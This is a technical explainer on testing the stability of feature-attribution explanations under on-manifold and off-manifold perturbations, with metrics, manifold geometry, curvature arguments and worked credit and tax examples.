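# On-manifold and off-manifold perturbations in tests of explanation stability

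## How the stability of an explanation is tested

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. An explainer is a method that takes a model and an input and returns such an explanation. Explainers are hard to check because for most models nobody knows the correct attribution. Researchers therefore test for properties that a good explanation should have. One is stability, which means that a slight change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. Many papers call this property robustness.

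To test the stability of an explanation, researchers perturb an input, explain the model's prediction again and measure how much the explanation changes. A perturbation is on-manifold if it keeps the input close to where real data lie, and off-manifold if it moves the input away, as random noise can. The same explainer can get a different stability score on the same model depending on which kind of perturbation the test uses.

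### One prediction and six explainers

Suppose a credit model reads four features of an applicant (income, debt, years in the current job, missed payments) and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. It outputs 0.60 for the average applicant and 0.72 for one other applicant. An explainer returns four numbers for the second applicant's prediction: +0.21 for income, −0.13 for debt, +0.06 for years in the job and −0.02 for missed payments. These sum to 0.12, the difference between the two outputs. Income raised the prediction most and debt lowered it most.

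Explainers differ in what they count as a contribution. The simplest measure is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map which pixels of an image matter for a class. A gradient is the slope at one point, so it can be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x=2$ is 0.

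Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies by how far each feature moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left[\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(t)\big)\,dt\right]\cdot (x_i - x'_i), \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in the output. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

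DeepLIFT also uses a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back through the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) motivates the method with an example of instability, a single ReLU unit that outputs zero until its input $x$ reaches 10. As $x$ passes 10, its attribution under gradient times input jumps from zero to slightly more than 10, although the output has barely changed. DeepLIFT's attribution, with a reference of zero, grows smoothly from zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), distributes the output score backwards layer by layer to the input features, keeping the total constant.

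LIME and SHAP can work without access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples points around the input, queries the model on them and fits a simple model, often linear, whose coefficients serve as the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so general-purpose implementations such as KernelSHAP evaluate only a sample of them.

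An attribution also depends on the explainer's settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), and each is correct for its baseline. A stability test therefore has to hold such settings fixed and change only the input.

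### The data manifold

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the data manifold, within the space of possible inputs. Credit data, for example, contain hardly any applicants with tiny incomes and enormous debts, because few lenders would have lent them the money. The model will still output a probability if given such an applicant.

A circle of radius 1 centered at the origin of a plane illustrates these terms. A point in the plane has two coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 2. A point on the circle can be specified by its angle alone, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. At the point (1, 0) the circle runs vertically, so the tangent direction is vertical and the normal direction, which is perpendicular to it, is horizontal.

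A step of length 0.1 from (1, 0) along the tangent ends at (1, 0.1), which is $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ from the centre and therefore about 0.005 off the circle. A step of the same length outward along the normal ends at (1.1, 0), which is 0.1 off the circle. The second point is about twenty times as far from the data as the first, though both are equally far from the original point. For short tangent steps, the distance from the circle is roughly proportional to the square of the step length, so a step of 0.01 ends only about 0.00005 off the circle, but a long perturbation has to follow the curve to stay on the manifold.

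A smooth surface of intrinsic dimension $d$ in a space of ambient dimension $m$ has $d$ independent tangent directions and $m-d$ normal directions at each point. For real tabular data, nobody knows the surface, and a categorical column has no directions in the strict sense. In an experiment, "on-manifold" therefore means that the perturbed inputs came from a procedure its designers expect to stay near the data.

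### The test in five steps

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes stability tests as having two stages, first finding inputs similar to the original and then comparing the attributions. Splitting these stages into smaller steps is useful because each step involves a choice that can change the score.

1. Generate neighbours. A generator, which may be a noise formula or a learned model, produces a set of perturbed inputs around the original. This set is the neighbourhood.
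2. Apply the class filter. Discard every neighbour for which the model predicts a different class from the original's.
3. Explain each remaining neighbour with the same explainer and the same settings.
4. Compare each of these explanations with the original explanation, by a distance or by a correlation.
5. Aggregate the comparisons into one stability score, usually by taking their mean or their worst value.

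The third step takes the most computation. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls per explanation, so a neighbourhood of 100 points takes 2,000 to 30,000 calls per original input.

The class filter excludes perturbed inputs whose predicted class has changed, because a changed prediction is a good reason for a changed explanation. If the credit model gives a perturbed applicant a 0.48 chance of repaying and the cut-off is 0.50, the explanation now has to account for a refusal. But the filter can remove most of a neighbourhood. Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. With noise between −0.06 and 0.06, it got 85% wrong. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the correct class, and a mean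 over those 25 would describe a small and unusual part of the neighbourhood.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, tune the size of the perturbation until, on average, at least 95% of the neighbours keep the original's predicted class. Kiourti and colleagues also require the model's raw score for that class to stay within a fixed margin of the original's. They add this condition because two inputs can share a predicted class even when their scores are quite different.

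### Three stability scores

In the formulas below, $e(x)$ is the explanation of the input $x$, $\tilde x$ is a neighbour, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length.

The local Lipschitz estimate comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, over all points within a radius $\epsilon$:

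$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(\tilde x)\|}{\|x - \tilde x\|}$$

(Their paper prints "argmax", though the quantity they use is the maximum itself.) Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \le r} \|e(\tilde x) - e(x)\|$$

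For the same radius, max-sensitivity can never exceed $r$ times the Lipschitz value. Neither formula contains a class filter. Vascotto and colleagues do build one into their neighbourhood $\mathcal N(x)$, and average a rank correlation over it:

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N(x)|}\sum_{\tilde x \in \mathcal N(x)} \rho\big(e(x), e(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on how the two explanations rank the features. With $m$ features and no ties, it is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$.

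For the credit applicant, suppose the generator produced three neighbours and all three passed the class filter. Distances between inputs are in standardised units.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments | Input distance | Explanation distance | Ratio | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.02 | | | | |
| Neighbour A | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
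| Neighbour B | 0.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Neighbour C | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | −0.6 |

The original order, from highest attribution to lowest, is income, years in job, missed payments, debt. In neighbour B the two middle features swap places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. In neighbour C every feature moves two places, so the sum is 16 and $\rho = 1 - 96/60 = -0.6$. The mean $\rho$ over the three neighbours is 0.4.

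Over these three points, the Lipschitz estimate is 4.5 and comes from neighbour B, which is very close to the original. Max-sensitivity is 0.32 and comes from neighbour C, whose explanation changed the most. So the neighbour that counts as the worst case can depend on the score, and a generator that places its neighbours at different distances can change one score without changing another.

The score that Vascotto and colleagues use can range from −1 to 1 because it is a mean of Spearman coefficients, although they state that it lies between 0 and 1 by definition. A neighbourhood in which every explanation reverses the original order scores −1. A high Spearman mean indicates stability, whereas a high Lipschitz estimate or a high max-sensitivity indicates instability. When Vascotto and colleagues list higher scores for on-manifold neighbourhoods among the properties a stability measure should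 have, they mean a scale on which higher is more stable.

A rank correlation does not depend on the units of the attributions, which makes it easier to compare explainers whose outputs have different scales. Multiplying every attribution by ten increases the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity tenfold but leaves Spearman's coefficient unchanged. However, a rank correlation also does not reflect the size of the attributions, so two features with attributions near zero can swap ranks and lower the score even though nothing important has changed.

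Whoever runs the test must also decide whether to rank attributions by signed or absolute value. If only the debt attribution changed, from −0.13 to +0.13, ranking by absolute value would give $\rho = 1$ and ranking by signed value would give 0.4. Vascotto and colleagues use absolute values for one way of combining explainers and signed values for another.

Yeh and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity is finite whenever the attributions are, whereas the Lipschitz estimate may be unbounded for gradient explanations of ReLU networks, a common setting. The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. Between two points at distance $t$ on either side of zero, the explanation changes by 1 and the input by $2t$. Their ratio, $1/(2t)$, grows without limit as $t$ shrinks, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.

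None of the three scores measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Yeh and colleagues note that an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input has the best possible max-sensitivity. It also has a Lipschitz estimate of 0 and, provided the numbers are not all equal, a Spearman mean of 1. A correct explanation can have a worse Lipschitz estimate. The gradient of $f = x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which changes exactly as much as the input does, so its Lipschitz estimate is 1 everywhere.

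Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that whether an explanation should be stable where the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to trace every influence, including erratic ones, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across a neighbourhood. These two aims need not always conflict. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient explanations over noisy copies of handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23. Unfaithfulness, which they measured as the mean squared gap between the output change an explanation implies and the actual change, also fell, from 4.12 to 1.84.

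### Random perturbations, worst-case perturbations and reruns

A test with random perturbations draws neighbours of an input from a distribution and measures how the explanation varies across them. A worst-case or adversarial test searches for the neighbour that changes the explanation most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did both. When they added Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely moved, but several explanations, including LIME's, changed considerably. They also searched for neighbours of a photograph of a bull mastiff and found a nearly indistinguishable image for which the model predicted the same class with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. The gradient maps of the two images were very different.

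Papers that use the same formula can run different kinds of test. For the Lipschitz estimate, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each new point based on the earlier ones, limited to 200 calls to the explainer (40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower). *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives the same formula with the same radius of 0.1, but estimates the maximum from 30 sampled points. The maximum over a sample can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. If the points that give large values make up 1% of the neighbourhood, 30 independent uniform draws miss all of them with probability $0.99^{30}$, about 74%.

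The comparison in step four can obscure the difference between the two kinds of test. For images, a common measure is top-$k$ intersection, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that two explanations have in common. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), found that a random perturbation can look as damaging as a purpose-built attack under such measures, because they count a shift of one or two pixels as a loss. On two sets of small greyscale images, the intersection for Integrated Gradients was near 40%, but it rose above 90% when they also accepted matches one pixel away.

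Whether a test uses worst-case or random perturbations is independent of whether those perturbations stay on the data manifold. Random noise can move an input off the manifold, and a search for the worst neighbour can be restricted to realistic inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in effect ran such a restricted search on a table of criminal-justice records, where they looked for the largest Lipschitz ratio among pairs of real test cases. Comparing an adversarial off-manifold test with a random on-manifold one would therefore change two things at once.

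Some explanations also vary between runs on the same, unperturbed input. LIME draws new sample points at each call, so its coefficients can differ in size or even in sign from one run to the next, as Vascotto and colleagues note. Sampled versions of SHAP vary for the same reason. When they sample random orders of the features, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP return the same result every time for a fixed model, input and settings.

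In a stability test, this rerun variation adds to any change the perturbation causes, and the Lipschitz ratio magnifies it when the two inputs are close. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01, a neighbour at distance 0.001 will show a ratio of about 10 even when the perturbation had no effect. Explaining the unperturbed input several times measures this variation, which can then be subtracted or at least reported. Vascotto and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving LIME and SHAP out of their experiments, which compare DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

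## Why leaving the data manifold can change an explanation more

Vascotto and colleagues turn the expected difference between the two kinds of test into an inequality, which they call Property 4. If $\mathcal N$ is an on-manifold neighbourhood of the input $x$ and $\bar{\mathcal N}$ is an off-manifold one, then

$$\hat R(x, \mathcal N) > \hat R(x, \bar{\mathcal N})$$

where $\hat R$ is the stability score. They give a one-sentence reason: on-manifold perturbations better reflect the data distribution and the manifold that the model has learned, and "therefore exhibit greater robustness scores". They posit this as a desirable property and do not prove it. Later they compare average scores from their own experiments and report that the property holds.

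As written, the inequality covers every input, model and explainer, so an average cannot establish it. It also cannot be true without conditions, because an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input gets the same score in both neighbourhoods, which violates the strict inequality. Property 4 is more useful as a hypothesis about particular models and explainers.

Random noise moves inputs off the data manifold when the data have many more dimensions than the manifold, and the training data do not determine the model's behaviour there. The usual argument is that explanations therefore change faster off the manifold. This does not follow, because how fast they change depends on the model and the explainer.

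### Random noise is mostly perpendicular to the manifold

Isotropic noise has no preferred direction. Independent Gaussian noise of the same size on every feature is an example. Take a random noise vector of length 1 in a space of ambient dimension $m$, and rotate the axes so that the first $d$ of them lie along the manifold. The squares of the $m$ coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, $1/m$. The tangent directions therefore have an expected squared share of $d/m$, and the normal directions have the rest:

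$$\text{expected normal share} = \frac{m-d}{m}$$

Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* to explain why random perturbations of an image generator's starting noise barely change its images. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the intrinsic dimension were 24, the normal share would be 760/784, or about 97%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel would then have a tangent part about 0.24 long and a normal part about 1.38 long.

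The 24 is a rough stand-in for the intrinsic dimension. Fukumizu and colleagues perturbed the generator's starting noise and found that 24 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the resulting images. When they perturbed a later stage of the generation process, the number rose to 181. In a separate analysis of the same kind of generator, about 100 directions stood out, which would make the normal share 87%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, Fukumizu and colleagues cite estimates usually below 100, which would make the normal share about 97% or more.

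In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues needed no estimate because they generated digit images from a model with a known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions. They report that the tangent part of a random vector has about 0.1 of the vector's length. The tangent part therefore accounts for about 1% of the squared length, and the normal part for about 99%.

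The same formula gives much smaller normal shares for many tables. Vascotto and colleagues used eight data sets with 7 to 21 features each, after removing features that were highly correlated with others. If a table with 7 features had an intrinsic dimension of 5, the normal share of isotropic noise would be only 2/7, or 29%. Removing correlated features also lowers the share, because a feature that nearly duplicates another adds a normal direction.

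### What the training data leave open

Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour far from the data manifold as extrapolation, because training never included such inputs. A theorem by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, makes this precise for inputs on the manifold itself. Take any smooth function $f$ on the data manifold, and choose any smoothly varying slopes in the normal directions. There is then a smooth function $F$ on the whole input space that equals $f$ on the manifold and has exactly the chosen normal slopes there. (The manifold must satisfy some technical conditions, such as containing its own limit points.)

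The proof is short when the manifold is flat. Let $t$ be the position along the manifold and $n$ the distance from it, so that real data have $n = 0$. If the chosen slope at $t$ is $v(t)$, define

$$F(t,n) = f(t) + v(t)\,n$$

At $n=0$ the second term vanishes, so $F$ equals $f$ on all real data, and the derivative of $F$ with respect to $n$ is $v(t)$. Anders and colleagues handle a curved manifold by dividing it into patches, choosing coordinates in which each patch is flat, applying the same formula to each, and blending the results with smooth weights that sum to 1. The weights' derivatives therefore sum to 0, so the blending does not change the slopes.

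Even unlimited real data would determine the model's outputs and tangent slopes on the manifold, but not its slopes in directions normal to the manifold. A gradient explanation includes both kinds of slope. When most directions are normal to the manifold, the data can leave most of the explanation unconstrained.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a tax that is always 40% of income. Suppose a linear model scores applicants by their income and tax. With weights (1, 0), the score is the income. With weights (0.6, 1), the score is $0.6 \times \text{income} + \text{tax}$, which also equals the income because tax = 0.4 × income. For someone who earns 50 and pays 20, both models output 50. They differ only on impossible inputs. For an income of 50 and a tax of 25, the first model still outputs 50, but the second outputs 55.

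The two gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 1). Judging by the first, tax does not matter, while judging by the second, it matters more than income. Yet no test on real applicants could tell the models apart. Explanations can therefore mislead, because a model's accuracy on real data does not constrain the part of its gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the manifold.

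The theorem shows which functions exist, but not which one training will produce. Anders and colleagues say that training leaves the normal parts "essentially chosen at random". In the linear tax model, for example, every gradient step on the training loss changes the weights by a multiple of a real input, and all real inputs are multiples of (1, 0.4). The part of the weights along the normal direction (0.4, −1) therefore keeps its random starting value.

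Regularisation can remove this randomness. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, keeps the weights of a linear model within the span of the data. In the tax example, the smallest weights that reproduce the income are about (0.86, 0.34). These weights are a multiple of (1, 0.4), so their normal part is zero and a step in the normal direction does not change the output.

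### An undetermined explanation can still be stable

The tax example shows that the data do not determine the gradient, but it does not show that the gradient is unstable. Each linear model has the same gradient at every input, on or off the manifold, so its Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are 0 and its Spearman mean is 1 in any neighbourhood. Retraining the model from a different starting point could change the explanation a great deal, but perturbing the input, as a stability test does, would not change it.

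The results for the same two models are different with Integrated Gradients. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, the attribution of each feature is its weight times its value, so it changes with the input even though the gradient does not. The table shows the Euclidean distance the attributions move for a step of length 1 along the manifold and for one perpendicular to it.

| Weights on income and tax | Step along the manifold | Step off the manifold |
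|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 1) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The two models give identical outputs for every real applicant, but the first model's attributions change more along the manifold and the second model's change more off it. Whether Property 4 holds can therefore depend entirely on model behavior that the training data do not determine.

The result also depends on whether stability is measured by rank correlation or Euclidean distance. With weights (0.6, 1), the attributions for the applicant who earns 50 and pays 20 are 30 for income and 20 for tax. Along the manifold they stay in the ratio 3 to 2, so the ranking never changes. Off the manifold, the ranking reverses when the tax exceeds 60% of the income. With weights (1, 0), tax always has an attribution of zero, and income ranks first for any positive income. The Spearman score would then be 1 in both neighbourhoods, whereas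 the Euclidean distance showed greater stability off the manifold.

### How second derivatives decide the comparison

For gradient explanations of a smooth model, the comparison comes down to second derivatives. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how fast the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

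$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

The smallest example that can represent both kinds of step has one tangent direction $t$ and one normal direction $n$, with the data on the line $n=0$. The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Let

$$f(t,n) = \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 + b\,tn + \tfrac{c}{2}n^2, \qquad \nabla f = (at+bn,\; bt+cn), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix}$$

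A step of length $s$ along the manifold changes the gradient by $(as, bs)$, and a step of the same length off the manifold changes it by $(bs, cs)$. The sizes of these changes are

$$\text{along: } s\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \qquad\qquad \text{off: } s\sqrt{b^2+c^2}$$

The number $b$ contributes equally to both. The explanation therefore changes more off the manifold only if $|c|$ is greater than $|a|$, meaning that the output curves more sharply perpendicular to the data than along them. For steps of length 0.1:

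| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Change along the manifold | Change off the manifold | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.41 | on-manifold |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | off-manifold |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | neither |

On real data $n=0$, so the output is $\tfrac{a}{2}t^2$, and the data determine $a$ but not $b$ or $c$. Since $b$ also affects how the explanation changes along the manifold, even a purely on-manifold test partly measures behaviour that the data did not determine.

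Either coefficient could plausibly be the larger one. The data don't constrain $c$, so a model may bend sharply just off the manifold without losing accuracy, but it may also bend very little there. Along the manifold, a classifier often has to bend to separate classes. If its output follows a logistic curve that rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as $t$ goes from −0.2 to 0.2, the second derivative along the manifold reaches about 9.6 on either side of the class boundary, and $|c|$ would have to exceed that for Property 4 to hold there.

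The high normal share of random noise does not settle the matter. With many dimensions, let $h_T$ be the average squared change in the gradient per unit step in a tangent direction, and $h_N$ the same average for normal directions. For on-manifold noise of length $s$ that is spread evenly over the tangent directions, the expected squared change is $s^2h_T$. For isotropic noise of the same length it is

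$$s^2\left(\frac{d}{m}\,h_T + \frac{m-d}{m}\,h_N\right)$$

This is larger than $s^2 h_T$ exactly when $h_N$ is larger than $h_T$, for any $d$ and $m$. With a normal share of 97%, an isotropic test measures almost only $h_N$. If $h_N$ were a quarter of $h_T$, isotropic noise would change the explanation only about half as much as on-manifold noise.

The comparison also requires steps of equal length. In the first row of the table, an on-manifold step would need to be only about three times as long as the off-manifold step to change the gradient as much. A generator that places its on-manifold neighbours further from the original than the off-manifold ones could therefore hide a real difference, while one that places them closer could produce a difference that doesn't come from the model.

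Other work also connects stability with curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites several earlier papers that link the sensitivity of attributions to the curvature of the model's output. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive bounds for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = \varphi(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $\varphi$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient of this model is $\varphi'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by at most

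$$\sup|\varphi''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|\delta\|$$

Their bound for Integrated Gradients has a similar curvature term and a second term, $\sup|\varphi'|\cdot\|w\|\cdot\|\delta\|$, which remains even if the curvature is zero. The linear tax models illustrate the effect of this second term.

The single-layer model also shows that an explanation can change a lot without changing a rank correlation. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. If $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, the multiple is positive and the ranking of the features never changes, however sharply the output curves. The Lipschitz estimate could be large while the Spearman mean stayed at 1. Property 4 comes from a paper that uses Spearman's coefficient, and for that score $|c| > |a|$ is at most a guide, because the features would also have to swap ranks for the score to fall.

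For a gradient explanation, $H\delta$ is a property of the model. The explainer gives the correct slope at both points, and the slope has changed between them. Kiourti and colleagues raise a related objection to stability measures, arguing that a measure should reveal the weaknesses of the attribution method and not those of the network.

### ReLU networks and curved manifolds

The second-derivative argument needs a smooth model, and many networks are not smooth. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, before any final softmax (the step that turns class scores into probabilities). Inside a region, $H$ is zero and the gradient is constant, but the gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions. How much a perturbation changes the gradient therefore depends on how many boundaries it crosses and how large the jumps are.

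The function $f(t,n) = t + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-0.05)$, again with the data at $n=0$, has gradient (1, 0) at every data point, so a step along the manifold never changes the gradient. A step of 0.1 off the manifold in the positive direction crosses the boundary at $n=0.05$ and changes the gradient to (1, 5), which also reverses the ranking of the two features. A step of the same size in the negative direction leaves the gradient unchanged. The worst-case change is therefore 5, and the mean over the two off-manifold steps is 2.5. If the ReLU acted on $t$ instead of $n$, the boundary would cross the manifold, and only steps along the manifold could reach it.

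The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect boundaries like the one in this example. If a unit in the first layer outputs zero for every training input, the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is also zero. Without weight decay, those weights keep their random initial values, so the boundary doesn't move. However, a ReLU network fits a curved function using the boundaries that cross the data, so it can also have many large jumps along the manifold.

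Integrated Gradients softens the jumps because it averages the gradient along a path. In the example above, with a baseline at the origin, the attribution of $n$ at (0, 0.1) is 0.25, whereas the gradient has already jumped by 5. Vascotto and colleagues used ReLU networks for seven of their eight data sets and a tanh network, which is smooth, for the eighth. All their networks end in a softmax, which is curved, so the explanations they tested can vary within a region as well as across boundaries.

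A common remedy for unstable gradients is to replace ReLU with Softplus, a smooth function whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. This turns each jump in the gradient into a narrow zone of high curvature, where the argument about $H$ also applies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* notes that such replacements can make the model perform worse.

Curvature of the manifold can also reverse the inequality, even for a smooth model. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the model outputs $5(r-1)$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. The output is 0 everywhere on the circle. The gradient has length 5 and points away from the centre, so it turns as the input moves around the circle. From the point (1, 0), moving 0.1 along the circle changes the gradient by about 0.5, while moving 0.1 straight outward does not change it. The extension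 theorem permits this steep normal slope because it does not affect the model's outputs on the data, but an on-manifold test measures the gradient's change of direction as instability.

A long off-manifold perturbation can also land back on a curved manifold. On the unit circle, for example, an inward step of length 2 from (1, 0) ends on the opposite side, at (−1, 0). Srinivas and colleagues make the general point that the flatter the manifold, the larger the off-manifold noise can be without reaching another part of it.

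### Models whose outputs are robust off the manifold

Some models have outputs that change very little off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues measure this with a ratio $\rho$, the expected squared change in the output from the normal part of the noise, divided by the expected squared change from all of the noise. A small $\rho$ means that the model's output is robust off the manifold relative to its overall robustness. They prove that, as isotropic Gaussian noise becomes very small, $\rho$ equals the squared share of the model's gradient that lies in the normal directions:

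$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{normal}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A tiny perturbation $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. The square of this change, averaged over the noise, is proportional to $\|\nabla f\|^2$. If we apply only the part of the noise normal to the manifold, only the normal part of the gradient contributes. So a model is robust off the manifold, in this sense, exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold. For the tax models, $\rho$ is 14% with weights (1, 0), 37% with weights (0.6, 1) and zero with the weights (0.86, 0.34) that weight decay favours.

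Robust training is meant to make a model's outputs less sensitive to perturbations, usually without any information about the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues suggest why it should still reduce off-manifold sensitivity first. If training penalizes the squared length of the gradient, the penalty is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. The normal part can shrink without reducing accuracy on the training data, whereas shrinking the tangent part makes it harder for the model to tell classes apart. They acknowledge that this argument is informal and rely on experiments to support it.

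In those experiments they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, perturbations off the manifold changed the outputs more than perturbations of the same size along it. As they strengthened robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell below on-manifold sensitivity, which at first stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

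Bordt and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this for robust models. On their generated digits, the tangent part of the gradient averaged 0.31 of the gradient's length in a standard model and 0.68 in an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on perturbations chosen to increase its error. For a random vector, the figure would be 0.1.

Their result for standard models is harder to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 experiment. On all six of their data sets, one of them based on CIFAR-10, the gradients of standard models were more aligned with the tangent space than random vectors are. This implies that, for very small perturbations of equal length, an average step along the manifold changes the output more than an average step off it. Srinivas and colleagues measured the opposite. They may have used perturbations too large for the gradient to predict the change, and the two studies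 also used different networks, images and autoencoders. Whether standard models have less stable outputs off the manifold may therefore depend on the size of the perturbation.

These results all concern outputs, and stable outputs do not guarantee stable explanations. With $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=4$ in the quadratic example, the gradient at the real input $t=1$, $n=0$ is (1, 0), entirely along the manifold, so $\rho$ is zero. A step of 0.1 off the manifold changes the output by 0.02, about a fifth of the 0.105 change from an equal step along it. But the off-manifold step changes the gradient, which is the explanation here, by 0.4, four times the 0.1 change from the step along the manifold.

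The theorem allows this because it deals with vanishingly small noise, whose effect on the output depends on slope but not curvature. Robustness to larger perturbations is more restrictive. In the quadratic example, keeping the output within 0.005 of its original value for a normal step of 0.1 requires $|c| \le 1$, which would remove the gap between the two scores if $a = 1$ and could reverse it if $|a|$ were larger. Robust training may therefore narrow or reverse the difference that Property 4 predicts, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for functions more complicated than a quadratic. For example, the term $0.001\cos(1000n)$ never differs by more than 0.002 from its value on the manifold, but adding it to a model can change the gradient by 1 within a step of 0.002.

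Bhusal and colleagues tested how adversarial training affects explanations on three image data sets. Under Gaussian noise that left the predicted class unchanged, gradient and Integrated Gradients maps changed less in adversarially trained models than in standard ones. But adversarial training worsened Relative Output Stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output and is better when lower. This happened for both explainers on all three data sets. For gradients on CIFAR-10, the value rose from 2.33 to 2.55. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which raises the ratio even if the explanations also change less.

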